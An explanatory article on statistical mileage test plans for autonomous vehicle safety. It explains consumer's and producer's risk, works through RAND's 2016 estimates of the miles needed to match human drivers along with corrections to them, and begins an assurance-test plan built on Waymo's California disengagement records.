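# Statistical test plans for autonomous vehicle safety: required miles, consumer's risk and producer's risk

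## How a pass-or-fail mileage test works

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, at least within its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to do so. Developers run these vehicles on public roads, often with a trained person at the wheel, and record how far they go and what goes wrong. A mileage test uses this kind of record to decide whether a vehicle passes or fails. Before the driving begins, the tester sets a test plan, which consists of a distance and a number of allowed failures, c. The vehicle passes if it covers the distance with c failures or fewer.

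A failure is whatever event the test counts, such as a death, an injury crash, any crash, or a disengagement, in which control passes from the automated system to the human test driver. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per mile.

Long before autonomous vehicles existed, manufacturers used this method to accept or reject batches of goods, and armed forces used it to accept or reject equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the common industrial form in its handbook of engineering statistics. A factory installs a complex new machine and monitors it for weeks or months. The machine passes if it breaks down no more than an agreed number of times, and the contract may impose penalties if the machine fails the test.

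A pass-or-fail mileage test is meant to determine whether a vehicle's true failure rate is low enough. The number of failures during the test also depends on luck, so a dangerous vehicle can pass and a safe one can fail. To calculate how likely each mistake is, the planner has to choose two rates. The unacceptable rate, λ₁, is the rate at or above which the vehicle should not pass; in work on autonomous vehicles, it is often the rate of human drivers. The acceptable rate, λ₀, is a lower rate at or below which the vehicle should pass. The consumer's risk (CR) is the probability that a vehicle with the unacceptable rate passes, and the producer's risk (PR) is the probability that a vehicle with the acceptable rate fails.

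These definitions are standard and appear, for example, in the US Department of Defense's 1996 *Handbook for Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments*. The handbook uses the mean time between failures, which is one divided by the failure rate. Neither risk can be zero, because that would take an infinitely long test, according to *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a manual for defence engineers.

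### The acceptance curve

Calculating the two risks requires a model of how failures arrive. The usual choice is the Poisson process, in which failures occur independently of one another at a constant rate. Over T miles, a vehicle with failure rate λ then has λT failures on average, and the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!. Since the vehicle passes with any count from 0 to c, its acceptance probability is the sum of those terms:

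P(pass) = e^(−λT) × [1 + λT + (λT)²/2! + … + (λT)^c/c!]

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) use the same calculation in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* to work out how far manufacturers must drive a car to validate an automatic braking system.

The plan fixes T and c, so the acceptance probability depends only on λ. A plot of that probability against λ is called the operating characteristic curve. It starts at 1 for a vehicle that never fails and falls towards 0 as the failure rate rises.

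Suppose the test counts injury crashes and the unacceptable rate is one per million miles, a round number chosen only for illustration. If the plan requires 3 million miles with no failures, a vehicle with a tenth of the unacceptable rate has a 74% chance of passing. The chance falls to 22% at half the unacceptable rate, 5% at exactly that rate, and 1% at one and a half times that rate.

The consumer's risk is the curve's height at the unacceptable rate λ₁, here 5%. The producer's risk is 1 minus the curve's height at the acceptable rate λ₀, which is 78% if λ₀ is half of λ₁. Because the curve falls as the rate rises, a vehicle worse than λ₁ has a chance of passing below the consumer's risk, and a vehicle better than λ₀ has a chance of failing below the producer's risk. Neither limit applies to vehicles with rates between λ₀ and λ₁.

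A longer test that allows more failures has a steeper curve. With 17 million miles and ten allowed failures, a vehicle with the unacceptable failure rate still passes 5% of the time, but one with half that rate now passes 77% of the time, and one with a quarter of that rate almost always passes.

When failure counts are small, the consumer's risk is best calculated exactly from the Poisson distribution. Many calculations instead use a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which is easier to handle and works well when there are many failures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper on fatal-crash rates, warns that this approximation is inaccurate for low crash numbers. The error can be large. For example, if a planner allows one failure, wants a 5% consumer's risk, and uses the simplest normal formula for the upper limit, the resulting test is long enough to expect 2.6 failures at the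 unacceptable rate. The exact consumer's risk of that test is 26%.

### The distance for a test with no failures allowed

The arithmetic is simplest when c is zero. Everything in the square brackets except the 1 disappears, and the probability of passing is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to the chosen consumer's risk at the unacceptable rate, and taking logarithms, gives the distance:

T = −ln(CR) / λ₁

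The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, so at a consumer's risk of 5% the required distance is about 3/λ₁. To pass, the vehicle must drive without failure for about three times the average distance between failures of a vehicle with the unacceptable rate. The multiple is 2.3 at a consumer's risk of 10% and 4.6 at 1%.

No shorter test can hold the consumer's risk to the chosen level. The formula explains much of the wide range in published distances. A vehicle needs 3,000 miles if the unacceptable rate is one disengagement per thousand miles, and 300 million if it is one death per hundred million miles. The second rate is close to the American one, which *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, puts at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

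A different rule of thumb, the "three times rule" for military and industrial equipment, allows one failure in three times the required mean time between failures, which gives a consumer's risk of about 20%. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US centre for test-planning statistics, criticises this rule for ignoring the producer's risk, with the result that acceptable systems fail. The criticism is fair, because by the Poisson formula, equipment with twice the required mean time between failures fails such a test 44% of the time.

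### What "95% confidence" means

Test reports seldom use the term consumer's risk and more often give the confidence level, which is one minus the consumer's risk. A vehicle that has driven 3/λ₁ miles without a failure is therefore said to have shown "with 95% confidence" that its failure rate is below λ₁. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the vehicle is safe enough.

The 5% is the probability that a vehicle will pass if its failure rate is unacceptable. Out of a great many vehicles with a rate of exactly λ₁, one in twenty would pass. This differs from the probability that a particular vehicle is unacceptable given that it has passed. Classical statistics, on which these tests are based, does not define that second probability. The true rate is a fixed but unknown number, and according to NIST there is no probability associated with it. Kalra and Paddock make the same point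 about the upper limit that a test places on the failure rate. Before the test, the limit is random, and the procedure will produce one above the true rate 95% of the time. Once the data are in, the true rate is either below the limit or not.

The probability that an unacceptable design passes can be very different from the probability that a design that passes is unacceptable. In a hypothetical example, developers submit 100 designs to a zero-failure test with a consumer's risk of 5%. Ninety designs have exactly the unacceptable rate, and ten are ten times as safe. On average, between four and five of the ninety pass, along with about seven of the ten, so roughly 38% of the designs that pass are unacceptable. If ten designs were unacceptable and ninety were good, that share would fall below 1%, even though the test and its 95% confidence would be the same.

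The probability that a vehicle is unacceptable given that it has passed, called the posterior consumer's risk, depends partly on the stock of vehicles being tested. Calculating it therefore requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate before the test. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to plan tests.

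### Allowing some failures

All the plans in the following table have a consumer's risk of 5%. The second column gives the length of the test as the number of failures expected over the whole distance at the unacceptable rate. At the illustrative rate of one injury crash per million miles, these figures are also the distance in millions of miles. The last two columns apply the Poisson formula to vehicles with half and one-tenth of the unacceptable rate.

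| Allowed failures (c) | Expected failures at λ₁ | Producer's risk, vehicle twice as safe | Producer's risk, vehicle ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 61% | 3% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 19.44 | 18% | under 0.1% |

The test in the top row requires the fewest miles but has a considerably higher producer's risk than the others. A vehicle with half the unacceptable failure rate fails it nearly four times in five, and even a vehicle with a tenth of that rate fails about one time in four. Zheng and colleagues note that zero-failure plans are popular because they need the fewest test vehicles for a given consumer's risk, but that they often have a high producer's risk. NIST similarly calls short tests in general less "fair" to the supplier.

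A failed test matters to the public as well as the developer. If the unacceptable rate is that of human drivers, failing the test may keep a vehicle off the road that would have had half as many injury crashes as human drivers.

*Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the US Defense Department's operational testing office (DOT&E), has a similar table for a consumer's risk of 10%. A test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a producer's risk of 58%, while one that allows five takes 18,550 miles and has a producer's risk of 32%. The distances are consistent with an unacceptable rate of one failure per 2,000 miles, and the producer's risks are consistent with a system that fails half as often. DOT&E sets no default for either risk and leaves each programme to justify its own. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives a typical range of 1% to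 20% for both risks in ordinary quality control.

Lowering both risks requires increasing both the test distance and c, the number of failures allowed. Increasing the distance alone makes every vehicle more likely to exceed the limit, so the whole curve drops, which lowers the consumer's risk and raises the producer's risk. Increasing c alone raises the whole curve and has the opposite effect on the two risks.

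*Reliability Demonstration Plans* explains how to choose the test distance and c together. For each value of c, the consumer's risk sets a minimum distance and the producer's risk sets a maximum. At low values of c, the minimum is longer than the maximum, so no distance satisfies both limits. The planner raises c until the minimum no longer exceeds the maximum.

Suppose the consumer's and producer's risks are each limited to 5%, and the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one. In the illustration, a test that allows twelve failures must cover at least 19.4 million miles to limit the consumer's risk and at most 15.4 million to limit the producer's, so no distance satisfies both. Both limits can be met once the test allows 22 failures, at 31.4 million miles, which is more than ten times the length of the zero-failure test.

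The extra miles reduce the overlap between the two vehicles' likely results. Over 3 million miles, the vehicles average 3.0 and 1.5 injury crashes, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.2, so the results overlap heavily. Over 31.4 million miles, the averages are 31.4 and 15.7, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 4.0. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the distance, while the standard deviations grow only with its square root.

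The required mileage depends even more on how close the two rates are than on the size of the risks. Engineers call the ratio λ₁/λ₀ the discrimination ratio, and *Reliability Demonstration Plans* gives its usual range as 1.5 to 3, with 2 a common choice. In the illustration, with both risks held to 5%, a ratio of 3 requires 15.7 million miles and allows nine failures, while a ratio of 1.5 requires about 81 million miles and allows 66. Applied to deaths, at a rate of one per hundred million miles, the second plan would require about 8 billion miles. Totals reach the billions when the event is very rare and the vehicle differs only modestly from its benchmark.

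### Two conventions for the same letters

The symbols α and β have opposite meanings in different branches of this literature. In quality control, the null hypothesis is that the goods are acceptable. Rejecting good ones is then the Type I error, so α is the producer's risk and β is the consumer's risk. NIST and the Department of Defense handbook follow this convention, and ASTM's standard on life testing (2021) also uses β for the consumer's risk.

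Papers on autonomous vehicles often start from the opposite hypothesis, that the vehicle is not safe enough, and test whether the data reject it. The Type I error is then passing an unsafe vehicle, so α is the consumer's risk. *Driving to Safety* and the paper by Betschinske and colleagues both use α this way, but Betschinske and colleagues add that the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 uses it for the confidence level. The symbols for the rates also vary. *Driving to Safety* uses λ₀ for the human failure rate, which is the unacceptable rate, λ₁, in the terms used here. The abbreviations CR and PR are less ambiguous because their meanings do not depend on which hypothesis is the null.

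### What the model assumes

Every figure so far assumes that failures follow a Poisson process. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this means that two failures practically never coincide, that the expected number of failures is proportional to distance, with a constant rate per mile, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. If these conditions hold, the tester can divide up the miles in any way. A hundred identical vehicles driving 10,000 miles each provide as much evidence as one vehicle driving a million.

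Autonomous vehicles can easily violate the independence assumption, because a whole fleet runs the same software. A fault in the handling of one confusing junction may produce several failures in a week as different vehicles pass through it. Suppose that failures always come in pairs and that the average rate per mile is unchanged. At the unacceptable rate, the expected number of events in a zero-failure test of the usual length is then 1.5 pairs instead of 3 separate failures. The probability of seeing no failures, which is the consumer's risk, is 22% instead of the nominal 5%. The producer's risk for a vehicle twice as safe falls from 78% to 53%. If the plan allows ten failures, both risks rise, the consumer's from 5% to 15% and the producer's from 23% to 25%.

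The constant-rate assumption depends on the vehicle staying the same. Zheng and colleagues use a constant-rate model for a system whose reliability has stopped improving, and a model in which the rate changes over time for a system that its developer is still updating. If the vehicle is updated in the middle of a test, the early miles were driven by what is in effect a different vehicle. Including those miles makes the new version look less reliable than it is if the update removed faults, and more reliable than it is if the update introduced them.

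Statisticians have tests for such trends. In an example in the NIST handbook, a machine fails ten times in 1,500 hours, including five times in the first 389, and the probability that chance alone would produce such a strong apparent improvement is about 1.1%. But these tests require failures, so they can't show whether a vehicle that passed a zero-failure test had a constant failure rate.

Under a fixed plan, developers may correct whatever caused a failure, but they must then restart the test from zero. Betschinske and colleagues stress that they may not extend a failed test. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk of 5%, but if testers may respond to one failure in the zero-failure distance by driving on to the distance for one allowed failure, a vehicle with the unacceptable rate has a 7.6% chance of passing one plan or the other. Repeated restarts also increase the risk. If the corrections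 don't lower the unacceptable rate, the vehicle has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this added risk because their rules account for repeated looks at the data from the outset.

The last assumption is that the mix of road conditions in the test matches the mix in service. The conditions themselves can vary. If a vehicle has one failure rate in dry weather and another in heavy rain, its total number of failures still follows a Poisson distribution, at the average of the two rates weighted by miles. The Department of Defense handbook calls for test conditions that represent the equipment's field use, and Betschinske and colleagues call for routes that sufficiently cover the situations the system will meet, including hazardous ones that nobody has yet identified. Similarly, DOT&E warns against pooling data from different test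 events to calculate a single average reliability.

Suppose a vehicle has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in dry weather and 5.5 in heavy rain, and a tenth of its miles in service will be in heavy rain. Its overall rate is then one per million, the rate treated as unacceptable in the illustration. If the vehicle is tested only in dry weather, its chance of passing the zero-failure test is 22% rather than 5%. That chance rises to 77% in a longer test that allows ten failures over 17 million dry miles, because the extra miles give a more precise estimate of the dry-weather rate, which is lower than the rate the vehicle will have in service.

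## RAND's 2016 calculation: the miles needed to match human drivers

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They were in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which caused deaths. At overall US traffic rates, 1.3 million miles would result in an average of 1.0 reported injuries and 0.014 deaths. Even a car ten times as deadly as the average vehicle would have had an 87% chance of covering that distance without a death, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of safety.

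Kalra and Paddock start from this record and ask how many miles autonomous vehicles must drive (1) without a failure to show that their failure rate is below a benchmark, (2) to estimate that rate to a given precision, and (3) to show that it is lower than the rate of human drivers.

The benchmarks are US death and injury rates for 2013, when crashes killed 32,719 people and injured a reported 2.3 million over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. They cover all motor vehicles and all roads because Kalra and Paddock consider a vehicle that can drive wherever a human can. Excluding motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average, would lower the benchmark and increase the test miles required.

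| Distance needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, without a failure, a rate no higher than the benchmark | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| To estimate a rate equal to the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
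| To show a 20% improvement on the benchmark, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The years in brackets are for an imaginary fleet of 100 cars that drive 24 hours a day, every day, at an average of 25 miles per hour, covering 21.9 million miles a year. In 2016 this fleet would have been larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of.

### No deaths: 275 million miles

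The first row is a zero-failure test. Kalra and Paddock work mile by mile. If a vehicle has probability F of a failure in any one mile, its reliability R is 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without a failure is Rⁿ. Setting that chance equal to one minus the confidence level C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is this small, ln(R) is almost equal to −F, so the required distance is −ln(CR)/λ₁, as in the previous section. At 95% confidence, this is 3.00 divided by 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, or 275 million miles.

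The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. That would cut the distance to 64 million miles, but a vehicle as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time. At 99% confidence, the distance is 422 million miles.

A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance (the consumer's risk) of passing the 275-million-mile test, and a vehicle with a 20% lower death rate has only a 9% chance. People sometimes describe 275 million miles as the distance that proves a vehicle as safe as a human driver, but Kalra and Paddock call it a lower bound. The distance needed to show that a vehicle is somewhat safer than human drivers is far greater.

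### Estimating the death rate: 8.8 billion miles

The second row is for measuring the vehicle's death rate, with no pass or fail result. The required distance depends on how precise the measurement has to be.

Under the Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean, so if x deaths occur, the standard deviation of the count is about √x. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so its half-width is 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. For a half-width of 20%, the tester must observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

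Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of deaths needed for the estimate. A 10% margin requires 384 deaths over 35 billion miles, and a 5% margin requires 1,537 deaths over 141 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock conclude from this result that the better the vehicles become, the harder they are to assess. This is true if the goal is to estimate the death rate to a given relative precision, because a vehicle with half the human death rate needs twice the distance, 17.6 billion miles, to produce the same 96 deaths. But a regulator deciding whether to admit a vehicle usually needs to know whether its death rate is below the benchmark, rather than what the rate is to within 20%. Showing that the rate is below the benchmark becomes easier as the vehicle improves.

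### Showing a 20% improvement: 5 billion miles, then 11 billion

To compare the vehicle with human drivers, Kalra and Paddock set up a hypothesis test with a consumer's risk of 5%. The human rate of 1.09 serves as the unacceptable rate, λ₁. They assume that the vehicle's true rate is 20% lower, 0.872, which serves as the acceptable rate, λ₀. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real improvement, so the producer's risk is one minus the power.

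The test uses the upper end of a confidence interval. After n miles with x deaths, the vehicle passes if

(x + 1.645√x) / n < λ₁

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail. To find the distance, Kalra and Paddock assume that the vehicle has exactly its average number of deaths, λ₀n. Substituting that for x and solving for n gives

n = λ₀ × [1.645 / (λ₁ − λ₀)]²

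which comes to 4.97 billion miles, or about 225 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

At 5 billion miles, the average count for a vehicle that really is 20% safer lies exactly on the pass mark. By chance, the actual count would exceed the mark about half the time and the vehicle would fail, so the producer's risk is 50%.

Kalra and Paddock therefore add a second term for the power:

n = λ₀ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₁ − λ₀)]²

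The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, or a producer's risk of 20%. The required distance rises to 11.3 billion miles, which would take the fleet 518 years to drive. The RAND report describes failing a better-than-human vehicle as perhaps the less worrying error for most people, but still a serious one, because it could delay a technology that saves lives.

It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of the improvement A, the fraction by which the vehicle's rate is below the human rate:

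n = [(1 − A) / A²] × (1.645 + 0.842)² / λ₁

The first factor is 2 for a 50% improvement, 20 for a 20% improvement and 380 for a 5% improvement. This is how Kalra and Paddock reach their largest figure, 215 billion miles for a vehicle 5% better than human drivers. They call this distance "almost ludicrous", and the fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive it.

### Checking the figures with exact plans

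RAND's formula uses the normal approximation, so exact Poisson plans provide a check. In 2013, Americans drove an average of 91.7 million miles per death. Multiplying this by the expected number of failures in each plan from the previous section gives the plan's length in miles. Every plan below has a consumer's risk of 5%.

| Allowed deaths (c) | Distance | Years for 100 cars | Producer's risk, vehicle 20% safer | Producer's risk, vehicle twice as safe |
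|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 12.5 | 91% | 78% |
| 1 | 435 million | 20 | 89% | 69% |
| 2 | 578 million | 26 | 88% | 61% |
| 5 | 964 million | 44 | 84% | 43% |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 71 | 79% | 23% |
| 12 | 1.78 billion | 81 | 78% | 18% |

For a vehicle twice as safe as human drivers, with the consumer's risk limited to 5% and the producer's risk to 20%, the shortest exact plan allows 12 deaths in 1.78 billion miles. RAND's formula gives 1.13 billion miles for the same vehicle and risks, so the exact plan requires over 50% more miles.

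At the shorter distance, both risks are higher than stated. Over 1.13 billion miles, human drivers average 12.4 deaths, and under RAND's rule a vehicle passes with seven deaths or fewer. By the Poisson formula, a vehicle with the human death rate has a 7.5% chance of passing, rather than the intended 5%. The vehicle twice as safe fails 28% of the time, rather than the intended 20%. Lowering the pass mark to six deaths would bring the consumer's risk under 5% but raise the producer's risk to 42%.

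The error comes from the square root in the interval. The consumer's risk concerns a vehicle with the human death rate, whose count has a standard deviation of √12.4, or 3.5. RAND's rule instead estimates the standard deviation from the observed count, and for a vehicle on the edge of passing that is √7, or 2.6. With too small an allowance for chance, the pass mark ends up too close to the human average. The remedy is to use each rate's own standard deviation:

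n = [(1.645√λ₁ + 0.842√λ₀) / (λ₁ − λ₀)]²

This gives 1.84 billion miles for the vehicle that is twice as safe, close to the exact figure.

For a 20% improvement, Kalra and Paddock's main example, the correction matters less because the counts are larger and the two standard deviations are closer. The corrected formula gives about 13 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The exact plan allows 121 deaths in 12.9 billion miles. At RAND's 11 billion miles, the consumer's risk is about 6% and the producer's risk is about 22%, so RAND's figure is slightly too low but sound.

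Another small correction is needed because one crash can kill several people, so deaths are not fully independent. The United States had 32,166 fatal crashes in 2015, according to the website Driverless Future, and the official number of deaths was 35,484, or 1.1 per fatal crash. If the ratio was similar in 2013, a vehicle with the human death rate has a 6.6% chance of covering 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Bringing that chance back down to 5% takes about 303 million miles. The correction lengthens the test, so it does not support the view that RAND's distances are too long. Driverless Future also rejects RAND's statements as "untenable in this form" and disputes their treatment of the problem as the estimation of a constant failure rate.

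### Other early estimates, and the choice of benchmark

Four years before the RAND report, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at Stanford, published a similar calculation in a blog post, *Driving at Perfection*. Google's cars had then driven about 200,000 miles, with occasional intervention by their safety drivers. Using a Poisson distribution, Smith (2012) estimated that the cars would have to drive more than 725,000 representative miles without a crash or human help to show with 99% confidence that they crashed less often than conventional cars. For fatal crashes alone, the distance was 300 million miles.

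Smith's 300 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million partly by coincidence. Smith used 99% confidence, at which RAND's benchmark would require 422 million miles. His figure is lower because he counted a more frequent event. Under the zero-failure formula, 300 million miles corresponds to one event per 65 million miles, compared with RAND's one death per 92 million. That rate would fit a count of vehicles involved in fatal crashes, since many such crashes involve more than one vehicle.

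For crashes of all kinds, Smith explicitly counts vehicles. He starts from 11 million crashes a year, including those not reported to the police, and an average of 1.7 vehicles per crash, and arrives at one crashed vehicle every 160,000 miles. RAND's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles includes a two-car collision only once. A fleet operator records every crash that one of its cars is in, so Smith's count is the better match for a fleet's own records. Against RAND's crash benchmark, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear to crash about 1.7 times as often as they do.

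In a 2016 book chapter on the release of autonomous vehicles, Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner estimated that one designed for motorways would have to drive about 6.6 billion kilometres, or 4.1 billion miles. They assumed that the vehicle was twice as safe as human drivers on the Autobahn and had a 50% chance of passing, which makes the producer's risk 50%. At RAND's American death rate, an exact plan for a vehicle that is also twice as safe as human drivers, with nearly the same chance of passing, allows four deaths in 840 million miles. The German distance is about five times as long, mainly because fatal accidents on the Autobahn are much rarer per mile than deaths on American roads as a whole.

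Starting in a narrow operating domain limited to the safest roads may make the driving easier, but if human drivers seldom kill anyone there, developers need longer to show that the vehicle is safer.

Differences between American states have the same effect. In the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the rate ranges from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A zero-failure test against the local rate would take about 637 million miles in Rhode Island and 188 million in New Mexico.

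The national fatality rate rose after RAND's calculation but has since returned to about the same level. It reached 1.38 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2021, fell to 1.19 in 2024 and was an estimated 1.10 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the zero-failure distance is 272 million miles.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release of 10 November 2026, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026 and a rate of 1.02, which would lengthen the test to 294 million miles. The full-year figure is the better benchmark because the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. Estimates for the same period also differ. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit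 organisation, gives a rate of 1.12, which would require 267 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly and acknowledge that allowing for its uncertainty would require still more driving.

### Can developers "drive their way to safety"?

In the RAND report, Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", meaning that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries involving autonomous vehicles before they go on sale. Some press coverage went further, such as Fortune's (2016) report that self-driving cars "can't be tested enough hours to determine their safety".

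Much of the argument depends on the miles being driven before the vehicles go on sale. At that stage, the developer has to pay for every test mile, usually with a trained person at the wheel. That person also interferes with the measurement, because taking over in time prevents a crash that the test is supposed to count. The developer can reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, but the result then depends partly on judgement. Once vehicles carry paying passengers without a driver, neither problem arises, and the miles accumulate as a by-product of the service.

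By then, the public has already been exposed to whatever risk the test was meant to rule out. The exact plan for a 20% improvement allows 121 deaths, and a vehicle that is 20% safer would average 113 over the distance. No regulator would approve a pre-release test with that many deaths. If the test miles replaced human driving, however, human drivers would have caused about 141 deaths over the same distance. As a middle course, Kalra and Paddock suggest that pilot studies may be essential before widespread use, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers. They also recommend regulations designed from the start to collect evidence and change in response to it.

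The number of years in RAND's table depends on the size of the fleet. A hundred cars need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, but 2,500 cars driving at the same pace need six months. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, which works out to 275 million miles in roughly 44 minutes and 12.9 billion in 34 hours. A commercial service can cover distances that were out of reach for the test fleets of 2016. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven about 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026.

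A large fleet also makes it easier to keep the vehicle unchanged during the test, which the assumption of a constant failure rate requires. No developer would leave the same software in its cars for 12.5 years, let alone 500. Six months is more realistic, although developers may well update their software more often.

The size of the true improvement matters even more than fleet size. The next table compares RAND's formula with exact test plans for deaths, at a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of at most 20%.

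| True improvement on human drivers | RAND's formula | Exact plan | Allowed deaths | Years for 100 cars, exact plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | about 222 billion | about 2,340 | about 10,100 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | 121 | 590 |
| 50% | 1.13 billion | 1.78 billion | 12 | 81 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 | 26 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 | 20 |

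The required distance falls by a factor of about 500 from the top of the table to the bottom. Two of RAND's best-known figures, 5 billion and 11 billion miles, assume a vehicle 20% better than human drivers. For a vehicle that prevents 80% of deaths, the distance is less than a twentieth as long. Kalra and Paddock chose the 20% improvement as an illustration and plotted results for other values, but headlines seldom include the assumption.

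The last two rows also show the limits of RAND's formula. For improvements above about 74%, it gives a distance below 275 million miles, the minimum for a consumer's risk of 5%. For a 90% improvement, the fleet of 100 cars would drive the formula's 70 million miles in little more than three years. Kalra and Paddock nevertheless write that no improvement between 5% and 90% would be practical to demonstrate with such a fleet, a claim that the exact plans support better than the formula does.

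The conclusion also depends on what the test counts. Soon after the report appeared, Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, suggested on an engineers' mailing list that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, reads off RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argues that self-driving cars will still have seat belts, airbags and the other features that keep crashes from becoming fatal.

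This is a reasonable proposal, but his figure is again the zero-failure distance. A vehicle with half as many crashes as human drivers would fail that test 78% of the time. Reducing this producer's risk to 18% would require a test that allows up to 12 reported crashes in 10.2 million miles, which would take Bishop's fleet ten years and RAND's hypothetical fleet less than six months. Google's cars would have failed the zero-failure test, because four of their 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles were severe enough to warrant a report to the Department of Motor Vehicles. That is not much evidence against them, since a fleet with the average rate of reported crashes would have had four or more about 24% of the time.

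Bishop's argument also holds only if the proportion of crashes that kill someone is no higher for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. The rates RAND uses imply one death for every 174 reported crashes. An autonomous vehicle could have half as many crashes and still kill more people if its rare mistakes happened at high speed, or if one software fault affected many cars at once. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new source of serious crashes. A test that ends after a dozen minor collisions cannot reveal such a problem.

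Another way to shorten the test is to relax the standard. Kalra and Paddock note that society might accept vehicles that are at most slightly worse than human drivers, expecting them to turn out better. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose the unacceptable death rate is 20% above the human rate and the vehicle's true rate is 20% below it. With the same two risks as before, an exact plan allows 36 deaths in about 3.6 billion miles, compared with the 12.9 billion miles needed to show that the vehicle is better than human drivers. However, a vehicle 20% deadlier than human drivers would pass 5% of the time, and one exactly as deadly would pass much more often.

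Even so, 3.6 billion miles would take the fleet of 100 cars about 166 years. RAND's conclusion about deaths therefore still holds after every correction here for a vehicle only modestly safer than human drivers, and engineers continue to look for other evidence to use alongside test miles. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) still consider real-world testing essential, but in combination with extensive simulation.

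## An assurance test planned from California's disengagement records

RAND calculated its test distances without using anything known about a vehicle before the test, and based them on deaths, injuries or crashes, all of which are rare. An assurance test uses earlier data about the product so that the test can be shorter. Meeker and Escobar coined the name in 2004, according to *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019). *Assurance Testing*, a chapter of a 2008 textbook by Hamada and colleagues, works out plans of this type for several kinds of data. Hamada's *Bayesian binomial assurance tests for system reliability using component data* (2014) uses tests of a system's components to plan the test of the whole system.

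Zheng and colleagues applied the method to autonomous vehicles in 2023. Their test counts disengagements, which happen often enough that a few hundred thousand miles of driving will include a useful number of them.

### Waymo's record, December 2017 to November 2019

California's Department of Motor Vehicles let companies test autonomous vehicles on public roads with a driver aboard, and required them to report each vehicle's disengagements and monthly mileage. From December 2017 the reports also gave the date of each disengagement, so statisticians could follow the disengagement rate over time. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Hong, Min and colleagues cleaned the first two years of dated reports from four companies. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes the public repository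 that now holds the files.

Zheng and colleagues use the Waymo part, the largest of the four. It covers 123 vehicles, 2,710,136 miles and 224 disengagements, or one every 12,100 miles. They fit a curve that allows the rate to change as the developer improves the system. In this Weibull growth model, the expected cumulative count for a vehicle that drives 1,000 miles every day is

Λ(t) = θ₁ × [1 − exp(−θ₂ t^θ₃)]

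where t is the number of days since 1 December 2017. The slope of the curve on a given day is the rate per 1,000 miles. Multiplying it by the distance a vehicle drove that day, in thousands of miles, gives the expected number of disengagements. The counts still follow a Poisson distribution, but with a rate that varies over time, which statisticians call a non-homogeneous Poisson process.

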